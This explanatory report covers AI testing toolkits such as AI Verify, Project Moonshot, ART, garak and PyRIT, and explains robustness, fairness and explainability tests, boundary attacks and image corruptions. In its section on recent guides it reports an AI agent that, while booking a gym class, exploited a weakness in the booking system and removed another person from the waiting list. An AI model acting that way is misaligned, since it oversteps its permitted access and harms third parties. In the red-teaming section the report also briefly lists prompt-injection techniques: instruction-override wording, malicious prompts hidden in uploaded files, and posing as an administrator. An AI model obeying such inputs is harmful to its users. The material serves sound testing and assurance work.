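# AI Verify and other AI testing toolkits: what they test, and how far results carry from one application to another

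## What AI testing toolkits do, and how AI Verify developed

An AI testing toolkit is software that packages tests, and often checklists and report templates, so that people can use them on many AI systems. A company runs the toolkit on its system with some test data and gets scores, charts and a document it can show to managers, customers or a regulator. Two Singapore government agencies launched one such toolkit, AI Verify, in 2022, along with a written testing framework based on eleven principles, including fairness, robustness and accountability. The AI Verify Foundation now maintains the toolkit and has added tools for language models.

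### A credit model under test

A bank can train a model on past loans to predict which applicants will fail to repay, but it has to test the predictions before relying on them. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) shows the output of such a test. The report uses a fictitious firm, ABC Company, and mock applicant data, but the case is realistic. IBM also chose credit risk when it tried the pilot version of AI Verify, according to the foundation's *IBM's Journey Towards Responsible AI Adoption with AI Verify*.

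A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. ABC Company's model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds. It multiplies each fact about the applicant by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of default. It uses eight facts, including income, loan amount, age, gender and race.

An application is the model together with its instructions, data sources, filters, interface, users and purpose. For a bank, these include the form the applicant fills in, the database that supplies the income figure, the probability above which the bank refuses a loan, and the loan officer who may overrule the refusal. ABC Company gave the toolkit a model file and a file of test data, so the toolkit's scores describe the model and do not reflect how the loan officer behaves.

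The sample report includes a test of robustness, which is how well a system keeps performing when its inputs vary, whether by accident or because of an attack. The toolkit makes deliberate changes to inputs, called perturbations, and checks whether the output changes. In this test, it looked for perturbations that would change the model's prediction, and accuracy fell from 50% on the original data to 26% on the perturbed data. The foundation describes the drop as large, warns that the model may not be robust, and suggests adding noise to the training data.

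The commentary leaves out that random guessing would average 50% on a yes-or-no question, so the model would be useless to a bank even if the two scores had matched. This kind of robustness test compares a model with itself, so a useless model can do well on it. The 26% score also doesn't predict how the model would handle ordinary typing errors, because the software searched for changes that would lower its accuracy.

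Much of the rest consists of process checks, which are checklist items that a company answers with documents about how it built and managed a system. ABC Company went through 85 of them and answered "yes" to 32, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. A "yes" means that the company has documents to show. Some of those documents may describe tests, but the toolkit itself doesn't measure the system's behaviour at this stage.

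Whether a loan defaults eventually becomes known, but many newer applications have no right answer that later becomes known. The consultancy PwC tested one such application, a system that drafts personalised emails to clients of the bank Standard Chartered, using client data and the bank's market outlooks. There is no single correct email, so the testers needed an evaluator, meaning a rule, a person or another model that scores outputs. (An evaluator that is itself a language model is called an LLM judge.) The AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025) reports that PwC measured accuracy by the rates of hallucination (invented content) and contradiction. To test robustness, PwC generated a draft email several times and compared the versions. Software turned each draft into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and computed the cosine similarity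 between the lists. For two lists *a* and *b* this is *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

The word "robustness" therefore covers two different measurements. In the credit test, the testers measured accuracy as the input changed, whereas in the email test they repeated the same request and checked whether the answer changed. AI Verify's checklist includes whether a model gives the same output for the same input, but under repeatability. The difference matters when comparing test reports, because five nearly identical drafts can all contain the same wrong figure. From here on, robustness means performance under varying inputs.

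Testers of language models also rely heavily on benchmarks and red teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a metric and a way of scoring the outputs. Everyone who runs it uses the same inputs, so scores are easy to compare. In red teaming, a person or software probes a system interactively for failures. The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes some common techniques, such as wording a prompt so that the system ignores its original instructions, hiding a malicious prompt in an uploaded file, or posing as an administrator. A red teamer can follow up a partly successful attempt, which a fixed benchmark doesn't allow, but two red teams rarely run the same test, so their results are harder to compare.

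### What "verification" means

The name AI Verify can mislead, because people use "verification" for three different activities.

AI Verify uses "verify" to mean checking claims about a system. The Ministry of Communications and Information's launch announcement, *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), describes developers and owners verifying the "claimed performance" of their systems through standardised tests. *AI Verify*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, likewise describes the toolkit as letting developers demonstrate what they claim. If a bank claims that its model is right about 80% of applicants and the test gives 50%, the claim has failed. If the bank has made no claim about applicants with irregular incomes, there is nothing to check on that point, even if it matters to those applicants.

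Engineers usually use "verification" more strictly, to mean checking a system against a specification, a written list of what it must do. A specification for the credit model might require a given accuracy on last year's applicants and an answer within two seconds. The standard is then set before the test and does not depend on what the developer chooses to claim. AI Verify's checklist uses the word this way once, when it lists "Verification and Validation" as a development stage at which a company should have security measures. *Terms and definitions*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, defines assurance in a similar way, as aiming to verify that a system is "operating as intended".

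Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The proof can be very short for a logistic regression, but not for a model with many layers. Suppose a bank computes a loan applicant's score as *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₈*x*₈ + *b* and refuses the loan when the score is above zero. If no input changes by more than *ε*, the score cannot change by more than *ε*(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*₈|). Any applicant whose score is further than that from zero will get the same decision under every such change, so the changes don't need to be tested.

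*AIVT 2.0 Features*, the AI Verify Foundation's documentation for the toolkit's second version, describes AI Verify's technical tests as "black-box" tests, which work from a model's outputs without using knowledge of its inner workings. The toolkit does not attempt proofs. A black-box robustness test can show that damaging perturbations exist by finding some, but they may still exist if it finds none.

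### From the 2022 pilot to the 2026 guides

Singapore started with voluntary guidance, publishing its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and a second edition in 2020. Also in 2020, the European Commission set out plans to regulate AI by law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, those plans influenced what Singapore did next. Its regulators kept to a voluntary approach but expected closer oversight of AI everywhere and more demand for common standards. They started with the financial sector. In February 2022, ZDNET reported, Singapore released a software toolkit to help financial institutions check that they were using AI responsibly. Standard Chartered and HSBC had helped to develop one of the assessment methods behind that work and had applied it to credit risk scoring, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore led industry consortium publishes assessment*.

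Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which develops and regulates the country's digital sector, and its Personal Data Protection Commission released AI Verify on 25 May 2022. It was a "minimum viable product", a version with just enough features for early users to try and criticise. Ten companies had already tested it or commented on it, and more than 50 later showed interest in the pilot.

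On 7 June 2023 IMDA made the code open source and set up the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit body, to develop it further. The announcement, which Microsoft published as *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI* (2023), names seven premier members who would steer the work: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company owned by the state investor Temasek. The toolkit ran technical tests for three of the eleven principles (fairness, explainability and robustness) and relied on process checks alone for the other eight. ChatGPT had been out for half a year by then, but the toolkit could not test generative AI, according to the AI Verify Foundation's leaflet *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*.

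IMDA and the foundation filled that gap with a separate tool, Project Moonshot. *Singapore Launches Project Moonshot* (IMDA, 31 May 2024) describes it as an open-source toolkit that combines benchmarks and red teaming for language models.

Attention then shifted from models to the applications that companies build on them. In February 2025 the foundation and IMDA started the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which, according to TechNode Global, paired 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations that had put generative AI to real use, across ten industries. PwC's work on the Standard Chartered emails was part of this pilot. On 29 May 2025 the foundation also released a revised testing framework that covers generative AI as well as older kinds of model. The AI Verify Foundation's current page, *AI Verify Testing Framework*, lists 106 checks in total, compared with 85 in the 2023 sample report. Safety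 checks rose from 9 to 17, while fairness checks fell from 10 to 6. The documentation for version 2.0 of the toolkit still gives the total as 85. One company's "32 out of 85" and another company's later result may therefore be based on different questions.

The newest additions are guides. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which draws on the pilot, came out in January. So did a governance framework for AI agents, systems that use tools and act on a user's behalf with little supervision. A starter kit for testing agents followed on 14 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* mentions a user in Australia who asked an agent to book a gym class. In the process, the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. Agents needed their own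 guide because a test of the outcome alone could have scored this as a success.

### What AI Verify leaves undecided

When Singapore's officials announced AI Verify in 2022, they wrote that it does not define ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system is completely safe or free from risks or biases. IMDA repeated both points in 2023. The toolkit's leaflet expresses the point about standards as "no pass or fail".

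AI Verify does not set a pass mark, the score an application must reach to be accepted for its use. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the framework has a place for pass marks that regulators or industry bodies might define, but the pilot version included none because the technology, its uses and the testing methods were all changing fast. IMDA planned to collect pass marks for particular contexts as more companies used the toolkit.

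In the credit example, the company must decide whether a difference between groups is acceptable. One fairness measure in the AI Verify Foundation's sample report is the false discovery rate, the share of predictions of a given outcome that turn out to be wrong. The rate differed between the two gender groups by 4 percentage points for one outcome and 1 for the other. The foundation's guidance is that a company need do nothing more if it considers the gap negligible. On robustness, the commentary does describe the fall in accuracy as large, but it gives no threshold for a large fall.

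A company may also run the whole assessment on itself, which keeps its model and its customers' data on its own computers. But the company then selects the test data, and outsiders who read the scores have to trust that selection. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, warns more broadly in *Risky Analysis* that tools for governing AI can create false confidence unless somebody evaluates the tools themselves. The AI Verify Foundation acknowledges much of this in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describes the science of AI testing as nascent and as having "significant gaps".

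### From one application to another

Suppose the bank has a credit model with better scores than ABC Company's, and wants to use it in a second country or sell it to another lender. The weights are the same, but the applicants differ, and the relation between income and default may differ too. Or suppose the language model that drafts emails for Standard Chartered is also used in a chatbot for complaints. Some of the test results may still hold. AI Verify's checklist includes steps for companies to check a vendor's accuracy claim on their own test data, assess risks in each specific use case, and keep checking that live conditions match those for which they developed the system. It gives no method for predicting when an earlier result will still hold in a new application.

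Even a test result that carries over to another application may not be good enough there. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the main report on the 2025 pilot, points out that a healthcare application may have very little tolerance for hallucination compared with a company's internal helpdesk. An error rate that is acceptable for the helpdesk could therefore be too high for the healthcare application. Alex Leung, co-founder of the commercial testing firm Vulcan, told The Straits Times that open-source benchmarks and generic attack prompts are a useful starting point, but that proper testing has to fit the specific application, its connected tools and its data flows.

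Leung's firm sells such testing, and tailoring every test to every application is expensive. If nothing carried over, a standard toolkit would do little more than save programmers some work, and a buyer could learn nothing from a seller's test report. A test result transfers when it correctly predicts how a different application will behave. Only some results transfer, and a test report seldom shows which. What, then, can we conclude about one application from a test on another?

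## Choosing a toolkit: which systems it accepts and what it measures

Most toolkits suit only a few kinds of system, and a tester can usually check whether one fits before installing it. The toolkit has to accept the system's inputs, work with whatever access the tester has, and measure something that matters for how the system will be used. *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a post from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), notes that rule-based systems, predictive models and chatbots need different approaches to testing. A mismatch is obvious if the toolkit rejects the file, but harder to spot if it runs and gives a good score on a property that has little to do with the system's use.

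### What AI Verify accepts

AI Verify Toolkit 2.0 can run technical tests on models that work on tables or images, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Introduction* to the toolkit. The model has to output a category, such as "default" or "no default", or a number, such as a house price. The toolkit has no technical tests for models that work on text, audio or video.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Standalone model vs Model pipeline* describes three ways a company can give the toolkit access to a model. The simplest is to upload the saved model file, which works for tabular models built with the software libraries scikit-learn, TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, XGBoost or LightGBM. The toolkit feeds the test data straight into the model, so the data must already be in the form the model expects.

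Raw data often has to be processed before a model can use it. A bank may store income in dollars, for example, but rescale it for the model and fill in missing values with estimates. A pipeline packages these steps with the model so that the toolkit tests them together. Testing the pipeline can catch a mistake in the rescaling that testing the model alone, on correctly prepared data, would miss.

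Image models always need a pipeline. The AI Verify Foundation's *How to Prepare Image Datasets and Models* explains that the toolkit turns a folder of images into a table of file locations, so the pipeline must include code to open each file and convert the image into numbers for the model.

The company can also connect the toolkit to the model's API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. The toolkit sends rows of data and gets predictions back, so the model can use any framework and stay on its server. This may be the only option when a vendor won't hand over the model file. But the API connection handles only tabular data, so the toolkit can't test a vendor's image model without the vendor's files.

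Mismatched software versions can also block a test. The AI Verify Foundation's installation guide lists exact library versions, including scikit-learn 1.2.2 and TensorFlow 2.12.0. A model saved with one version of scikit-learn may not load properly in another, so a bank with newer software may have to rebuild its model file or use the API. The documentation is also inconsistent about which models the toolkit accepts. The installation guide lists only scikit-learn pipelines, whereas the page on access also lists Keras and PyTorch. The guide includes models that choose between more than two categories, but the AI Verify Foundation's *FAQs* mention only two-category and numerical models. Trying a small dummy model first is probably the quickest way to find out what works.

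According to the same FAQs, the model file and the test data file can each be up to 4 GB. ABC Company's credit model has eight weights and a constant, so it is far below the limit. At four bytes per weight, 4 GB holds about a billion weights, which is enough for many image models but not for the largest. The data file can be a .csv but not an Excel .xlsx, and categories such as "female" or "self-employed" have to be converted to numbers before any test.

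The FAQs also recommend 100 test cases, because more would take longer to compute. That may be enough for a trial run, but it is a small sample for making a decision. If a model gets 80 of 100 cases right, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

### Tests for some principles, documents for the rest

Version 2.0 of the toolkit tracks 85 testable criteria across the framework's 11 principles, but its technical tests still cover only fairness, explainability and robustness. The fairness tests compare error rates between groups and now include some from Veritas, a method that a consortium led by Singapore's central bank developed for financial firms. The Veritas tests can show how the trade-off between performance and fairness changes as a bank moves the cut-off for refusing a loan.

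The explainability tests estimate how much each input affects the model's predictions. One of them uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and split a prediction among the inputs that produced it. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when the inputs in the set *S* have this applicant's values and the others come from a background dataset, a sample meant to represent the population. With *p* inputs in total, input *j* gets the share

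*φ*ⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *j*. In words, the method reveals the applicant's details one at a time, notes how much the output moves when detail *j* appears, and averages over every possible order. For a score that is a weighted sum, as in the credit model, this reduces to *w*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − *x̄*ⱼ): the weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the background average.

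Suppose a bank's model lowers an applicant's default-risk score by 0.3 for each extra $10,000 of income. If an applicant earns $40,000 and the average in the background data is $60,000, the Shapley value for income is +0.6, which counts against the applicant. If the bank moves the same model to a country where the average is $30,000 and uses background data from there, the value for the same applicant is -0.3, which counts in the applicant's favour. Testers who report Shapley values therefore need to state which background data they used.

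The other two explainability tests produce curves. A partial dependence plot sets everyone's income to, say, $20,000, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other incomes. This can produce unrealistic applicants, such as someone with a tiny income and an enormous loan. Accumulated local effects mostly avoid this by moving each applicant's income only within a narrow band around its real value, then adding up the average changes in the prediction from band to band.

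None of these methods measures whether the predictions are right. ABC Company's model, which is 50% accurate, could still produce tidy curves. The methods can show that a model relies heavily on age, for example, which a bank would want to know, but they can't show that age causes default.

For everything else, the toolkit relies on process checks. The AI Verify Foundation's 2025 framework labels five of its more than 100 checks as technical testing. Three of the five apply to traditional models and match the toolkit's three principles. Three apply to generative models and cover safety, robustness and harm to individuals or groups (the robustness test applies to both types). So the framework has no technical safety test for a credit model and no technical explainability test for a chatbot. A few process checks also involve measurement. For the repeatability check, for example, the company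 runs the model with its own tools and records the result in a document.

A technical score can support a narrow, factual claim, such as that a model made more errors for women than for men on one set of applicants. A process check supports a claim about the company. For example, one check is whether the design sends uncertain predictions to a person for review, and a company can meet it with documents showing that it considered this. A bank could truthfully answer "yes" even if its loan officers approve those cases without reading them.

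Process checks can cover things that no test of a model's outputs can establish, such as whether the company had permission to use its training data or has a plan for switching the system off safely. Documents are the natural evidence for these. The total number of checks passed is less useful, because a published privacy policy counts as much as a method for detecting unusual inputs. Someone judging a report should look at which items got a "no" and ask to see the documents behind the important ones.

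### How other toolkits compare

AI Verify's sister tool, Project Moonshot, tests language models, which the main toolkit does not cover. The AI Verify Foundation's *aiverify-moonshot* page describes ready-made connections to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, for which the tester needs only an API key. To test a whole application on its own server, the tester writes a short connector. Moonshot groups its tests into "recipes", each with a dataset and a metric, and testers can add their own. Some recipes also turn a score into a grade from A to E. In one toxicity recipe, any score from 0 to 19 on a 100-point scale earns an A, but the grade does not take into account how much toxicity a particular use can tolerate.

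The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM moved to a Linux Foundation project in 2020, specialises in attacks on models and defences against them. According to the Linux Foundation's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page, it supports all popular machine-learning frameworks and all data types, including audio and video. ART therefore accepts a much wider range of inputs than AI Verify, but it tests fewer properties. Its attacks fall into four groups: evasion (inputs designed to cause errors), poisoning (tampering with training data), extraction (copying the model) and inference (learning about the training data from the model). Resisting these attacks doesn't mean that a model is fair or that it is accurate on ordinary inputs.

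Dioptra, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a platform for running and recording experiments, mainly on how attacks affect a model's performance. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a framework for testing language models and agents. The tester supplies a dataset, a way of running the model on it and a way of scoring the results. Because testers choose which tests to run with either toolkit, a buyer learns very little from hearing that a system was tested with Inspect unless the evaluation is named.

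NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT look for security weaknesses in language models. Garak is a scanner that runs many ready-made probes, while PyRIT is more of a kit for building automated red-teaming exercises. *AI security testing*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, reviews both along with ART.

| Toolkit | Accepts | Access | Measures | Version or last dated sign of upkeep |
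|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify Toolkit | Tables and images | Model file, pipeline, or API (tables only) | Fairness, explainability, robustness; process checks for all 11 principles | Test engine 2.2.1, later than August 2025 |
| Project Moonshot | Language models and applications built on them | API key or custom connector | Capability, quality and safety benchmarks; red teaming | 0.7.6, February 2026 |
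| ART | Tables, images, audio, video, text | Model's internals for some tests, outputs alone for others | Resistance to evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference | Regular updates in 2024 |
| Dioptra | Mainly models that the tester can run locally | Tester's own computers | Depends on the experiment; mostly the effect of attacks | First release 2022, new release July 2024 |
| Inspect | Language models and agents | API or local model | Depends on the evaluation and scorer | Public since May 2024 |
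| garak | Language models | API or local model | Known security weaknesses | Active in December 2024 |
| PyRIT | Language models and applications | API or local model | Resistance to automated red teaming | Active in December 2024 |

The 2024 entries are old for software of this kind, so a tester should check each project's latest release before choosing. Projects can stall quickly. When OWASP reviewed Prompt Fuzzer, another language-model tool, in late 2024, it had not been updated since the summer.

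AI Verify's developers have released updates steadily. piwheels' *aiverify-test-engine* page, which tracks releases of the toolkit's core library, dates version 2.0.0 to April 2025 and version 2.1.0 to August 2025. DepScope's *aiverify-test-engine* entry lists version 2.2.1, with no known security flaws, but shows only one registered maintainer and 112 downloads a week. The download figure may miss companies that install a ready-made copy of the whole toolkit, but it still suggests that few outsiders use the library, which leaves fewer people to find its bugs. Moonshot had reached version 0.7.6 by February 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. The page quoted above describes version 0.4.10, so Moonshot reports from different years may come from quite different software.

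### A loan model, a speech recogniser and a hospital chatbot

The loan model fits AI Verify almost perfectly, and the worked example in the foundation's installation guide is a credit model of the same type. The bank turns gender and race into numeric codes, saves its test data and the known outcomes in a .csv file, and uploads the model. If its data preparation is complicated, it should upload the pipeline instead. It can then get results on all three testable principles.

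The toolkit has no technical test of security, although the 2025 framework has 14 process checks for it. A bank that worries about someone copying its model could run ART as well, since ART works with scikit-learn models and includes extraction attacks.

AI Verify doesn't support speech recognisers, which turn recordings into transcripts. The toolkit doesn't accept audio, even through its API connection, which takes only tables. It also requires outputs to be categories or numbers, and a transcript is neither. Testers usually score transcripts by word error rate, (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*, where *S* is the number of words the system replaced with other words, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words actually spoken. If a speaker says 100 words and the system replaces 4, leaves out 3 and adds 1, the rate is 8%.

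A team could turn each audio recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and run the image tests on that. The results would be of little use, because AI Verify's image tests apply changes such as blur, and a blurred spectrogram doesn't correspond to a noisy room or a bad phone line. The toolkit also allows teams to write their own plugins, but the team would then be designing the test itself.

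ART accepts audio, and OWASP lists speech recognition among the tasks ART supports. But ART would measure how well the recogniser resists attacks, and a company that transcribes customer calls probably cares more about how it handles accents and background noise. To test that, the company needs recordings of people like its customers, accurate transcripts to compare against, and a short script to compute the word error rate for each group of speakers. AI Verify's process checklists would still apply, because they don't depend on the type of input.

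Feature tables can mislead a team choosing a toolkit. OWASP's review lists text as the only data type for PyRIT, but also marks speech recognition as a supported task. It lists only text for garak too, but marks detecting objects in images as supported. A team that read only the list of tasks could spend days installing a tool that has no suitable test.

Suppose a hospital has a chatbot that answers patients' questions by looking up the hospital's own leaflets. AI Verify's technical tests don't apply to it, although the generative AI checklist does. With Moonshot, the hospital can write a connector to the chatbot, run benchmarks for toxic output, and do red teaming. Moonshot also offers medical benchmarks, but a model can do well on general medical questions and still give the wrong fasting instructions for this hospital's scans. To test that, staff would have to write their own questions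 and correct answers and add them as a custom recipe.

What a test covers also depends on where the toolkit connects to the application. If the hospital gives Moonshot a key to the underlying language model, the test skips the leaflets, the instructions and the safety filters. OWASP advises testers to send their inputs through the application's own interface, with the same filters and settings as in real use. It also recommends testing the document search separately from the model, for instance by checking whether one user's login can retrieve another user's files. A question-and-answer benchmark could easily miss this fault, because the chatbot's answer might not mention the wrongly retrieved file. OWASP asks testers to list anything they left untested as a separate finding, which for this chatbot would probably include the document search.

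### When tools test the same system

Few studies run several toolkits on the same system and compare the results. OWASP's review rates tools on popularity, community support, scalability and ease of integration, which helps with choosing software but doesn't show which tool finds more faults. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman, Rachmil and colleagues (2024) compared garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval and found significant reliability problems in how the scanners decide whether an attack has succeeded.

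Such errors can make two tools report different failure rates for identical answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers to hostile prompts, and 5 are harmful. One evaluator flags all 5 but also flags 10 harmless answers, so it reports a failure rate of 15%. Another flags only 3 of the harmful answers and no harmless ones, so it reports 3%. In practice, the tools also send different prompts, which adds to the gap.

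A tester can separate these causes by saving the answers and scoring them again. Moonshot's detailed results include every prompt and response, so the tester can pass them to a second evaluator or have a person read a sample. If the evaluators agree, the difference between the tools' scores probably comes from their prompts, and the tester can then check which tool's prompts are closer to what real users will type.

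## Testing image and tabular models against altered inputs

AI Verify has two robustness tests. One searches, input by input, for a change that makes the model give a wrong answer. The other applies a fixed list of corruptions, such as blur and fog, to every test image and measures accuracy after each. The tester supplies the right answers for both, so scoring is easier than for a chatbot, though interpreting a fall in accuracy is harder than measuring it.

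### The boundary attack

The first test uses the boundary attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. The attack needs only the model's final label, so it works on any model a tester can query. Most attacks at the time needed the model's gradient, meaning how its output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, or at least its confidence scores.

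Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photo as a cat. According to AI Verify's *Robustness Toolbox* page, the test first adds enough salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) to make the model get the photo wrong. It then reduces the noise while the model still gets it wrong. The original version of the test starts from completely random pixels instead. Either way, the result should be a picture very close to the photo that the model no longer labels as a cat.

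In symbols, let *x* be the original image, *x*′ the altered one and *f* the function that gives the model's label. The attack tries to

minimise ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ subject to *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*),

where ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The software does this by trial and error. At each step it makes a small random move that keeps the picture at the same distance from the original. If the label is still wrong, it takes a small step towards the original, and keeps that step only if the label stays wrong. When far fewer than half of the random moves keep the label wrong, it makes later moves smaller. It stops when the steps towards the original are close to zero.

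The attack finds a small change, though not always the smallest. When Brendel and colleagues ran it ten times on one image, it reached two different solutions of similar size. It uses only the model's predicted labels, yet its typical squared change on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, was only about a third larger than that of DeepFool, the best gradient-based attack they tried there.

The attack is slow. It needed about 1.2 million predictions per image on ResNet-50, whereas DeepFool needed 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations. At 100 predictions a second, 1.2 million take more than three hours, and the 100 test cases that AI Verify's FAQs recommend would take about two weeks. A tester can stop much earlier and still get changes that people can barely see, but they will be larger than necessary. AI Verify's documented inputs for this test are the correct answers and, for images,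 the name of the column that holds the file names, with no setting for the number of steps.

### Reading the result

The documented output has four numbers: accuracy on the original data, accuracy on the altered data, how many samples the software altered, and how many it failed to alter. None of them measures how much the software changed the inputs. According to AI Verify's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide*, the output folder also contains images and other files. A tester may therefore be able to measure this by comparing the altered inputs with the originals.

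Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a model withstands altered images. The attack keeps an altered image only if the model gets it wrong, so every successful attack lowers accuracy. Suppose two image classifiers both fall from 90% to 5% accuracy. To fool the first, the attack only had to shift each pixel by a single shade of grey, but to fool the second, it had to add visible grain to the whole picture. The second model is much more robust, even though both have the same accuracy before and after the attack.

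Accuracy changes even more oddly when there are only two categories, because reversing a wrong answer makes it right. If an attack reversed every prediction, a model with 90% accuracy would fall to 10%, but ABC Company's credit model would stay at 50%. Its accuracy in the AI Verify Foundation's sample report fell to 26%, so the attack must have failed on some applicants or skipped them.

Toolkits also differ in which samples they count when measuring accuracy under attack. The glossary of the HEART library, another testing toolkit, distinguishes accuracy on all attacked samples from accuracy on those the model originally got right. If a model classifies 80 of 100 photos correctly and the attack makes it misclassify 60 of those 80, its accuracy is 20% on all the photos and 25% on those it originally got right.

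When an attack has no limit on how much it can change an image, a large number of failed samples suggests that the search went wrong, not that the model is robust. Such an attack should be able to fool almost any image classifier, if only by turning a cat into something that looks like a dog. The exception is a model that gives the same answer to every input, because no attack can change its predictions.

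The usual remedy is to report a curve that shows, for each size *ε*, the share of all inputs that the model gets right and for which the attack found no successful change of size *ε* or less. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, recommend these curves instead of a success rate at a single size, because an attack that does well at one size may do badly at another. A curve also lets readers check the sizes that matter for a particular use.

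### Blur, fog and other corruptions

The second test uses a fixed set of corruptions and involves no search. AI Verify's *Image Corruption Toolbox* page lists 19 corruptions in four groups: three kinds of noise, six kinds of blur, seven digital changes (such as compression, tilt, and higher or lower brightness) and three kinds of weather (rain, fog and snow). The software applies each at five severities, which makes 95 altered copies of every test image, and reports the accuracy for each corruption at each severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, had used the same four groups and five severities to build ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 75 combinations of corruption and severity.

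These results are easier to interpret than those of the boundary attack, because the report lists how the inputs were changed. But only some changes matter for a given application. The table below gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for a camera that detects obstacles on a road and a classifier that checks phone photos of skin lesions.

| Corruption at severity 3 | Road camera | Skin-lesion classifier |
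|---|---|---|
| None (original images) | 94 | 88 |
| Fog | 61 | 52 |
| Snow | 70 | 45 |
| Horizontal motion blur | 83 | 80 |
| Lower brightness | 72 | 82 |
| Defocus blur | 88 | 63 |
| Saturation | 91 | 66 |
| Compression | 90 | 84 |

Averaged over the seven corruptions, the road camera scores 79% and the lesion classifier 67%. Snow won't affect a lesion classifier in a clinic, where the problems are more likely to be poor focus, odd colours, dim rooms and compressed uploads. It averages 74% on those four. The road camera has to cope with fog, snow, motion and darkness, and it averages 72% on those. The lesion classifier therefore scores higher when each model is judged only on the corruptions relevant to its use. The results also show that the road camera needs work on fog, and the lesion classifier on focus and colour.

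Some corruptions can also change the right answer. Dermatologists judge lesions partly by colour, so a strongly saturated photo may look like a different condition, and the model's "error" may be reasonable. Severe corruption can hide the object completely. *SwordBench* (2026), a study of how to steer image models, left out severity 5 of ImageNet-C for this reason. Testers should check whether a person could still label a sample of the altered images, because a low score on images that people can't label doesn't show a flaw in the model.

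Testing at only five severity levels can also miss weaknesses. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, tested networks over a continuous range of corruption and found weaknesses that existing benchmarks had not detected. AI Verify lets testers choose which corruptions to run and set their own intensities, according to its *aiverify environment corruptions* page. The road camera's developers could therefore test many densities of fog. But "severity 3" may then refer to different amounts of fog in two reports, and a company can leave out the weather its model handles worst. A report should therefore list the corruptions and settings used.

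An early version of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), found that results on images of 32 × 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger ones. A company that shrinks its photos to speed up the test may therefore learn little about how its system handles full-size photos. This finding does not show whether a score on artificial fog predicts accuracy in real fog.

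### Why the boundary attack suits tables badly

AI Verify's corruption test is only for images, so a bank testing a credit model can use only the boundary attack. According to the toolkit's documentation, the boundary attack was "developed for image dataset" and should be used with caution on tabular data because it is not well tested there. Yet the worked example in the *Robustness Tests* guide is a credit model, and the guide doesn't repeat the warning.

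A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a bank computes an applicant's risk score as

2.1 + 0.4 × dependants − 0.02 × age − 0.00003 × income

and refuses the loan when the score is above zero. An applicant aged 35 with an income of $40,000 and one dependant scores 0.6, a refusal. For a formula this simple, we can calculate the smallest change that brings the score to zero without running an attack. Income rises by about a hundredth of a cent, age rises by about a month, and the number of dependants falls to −0.5.

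The calculation gives an impossible answer, minus half a dependant, because it treats one dollar, one year and one dependant as changes of equal size. If the bank recorded income in units of $10,000, its decisions would stay the same, but the smallest change by this calculation would be a rise of about $7,200 in income and a fall to 0.04 dependants. This problem hardly arises with images, since every pixel uses the same scale.

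An attack on a tabular model is informative only if the altered record is possible and the correct answer hasn't changed. If the software forbids negative values and income is in dollars, the nearest approved applicant has no dependants and is about ten years older. Such a person could exist, but they are a different person, and the bank may be right to decide differently. Adding a little noise to a picture of a cat doesn't change the correct label, but altering a loan record may change the facts on which the decision should depend.

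Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, attacked a model that sorts network traffic into normal activity and several kinds of intrusion, and found that the results depended heavily on the choice of attack. The model uses two numbers, including the bytes sent, and two categories, the protocol and the state of the connection. Its accuracy was 99.3% on 1,000 unaltered records and fell to 31.2% under the ordinary boundary attack.

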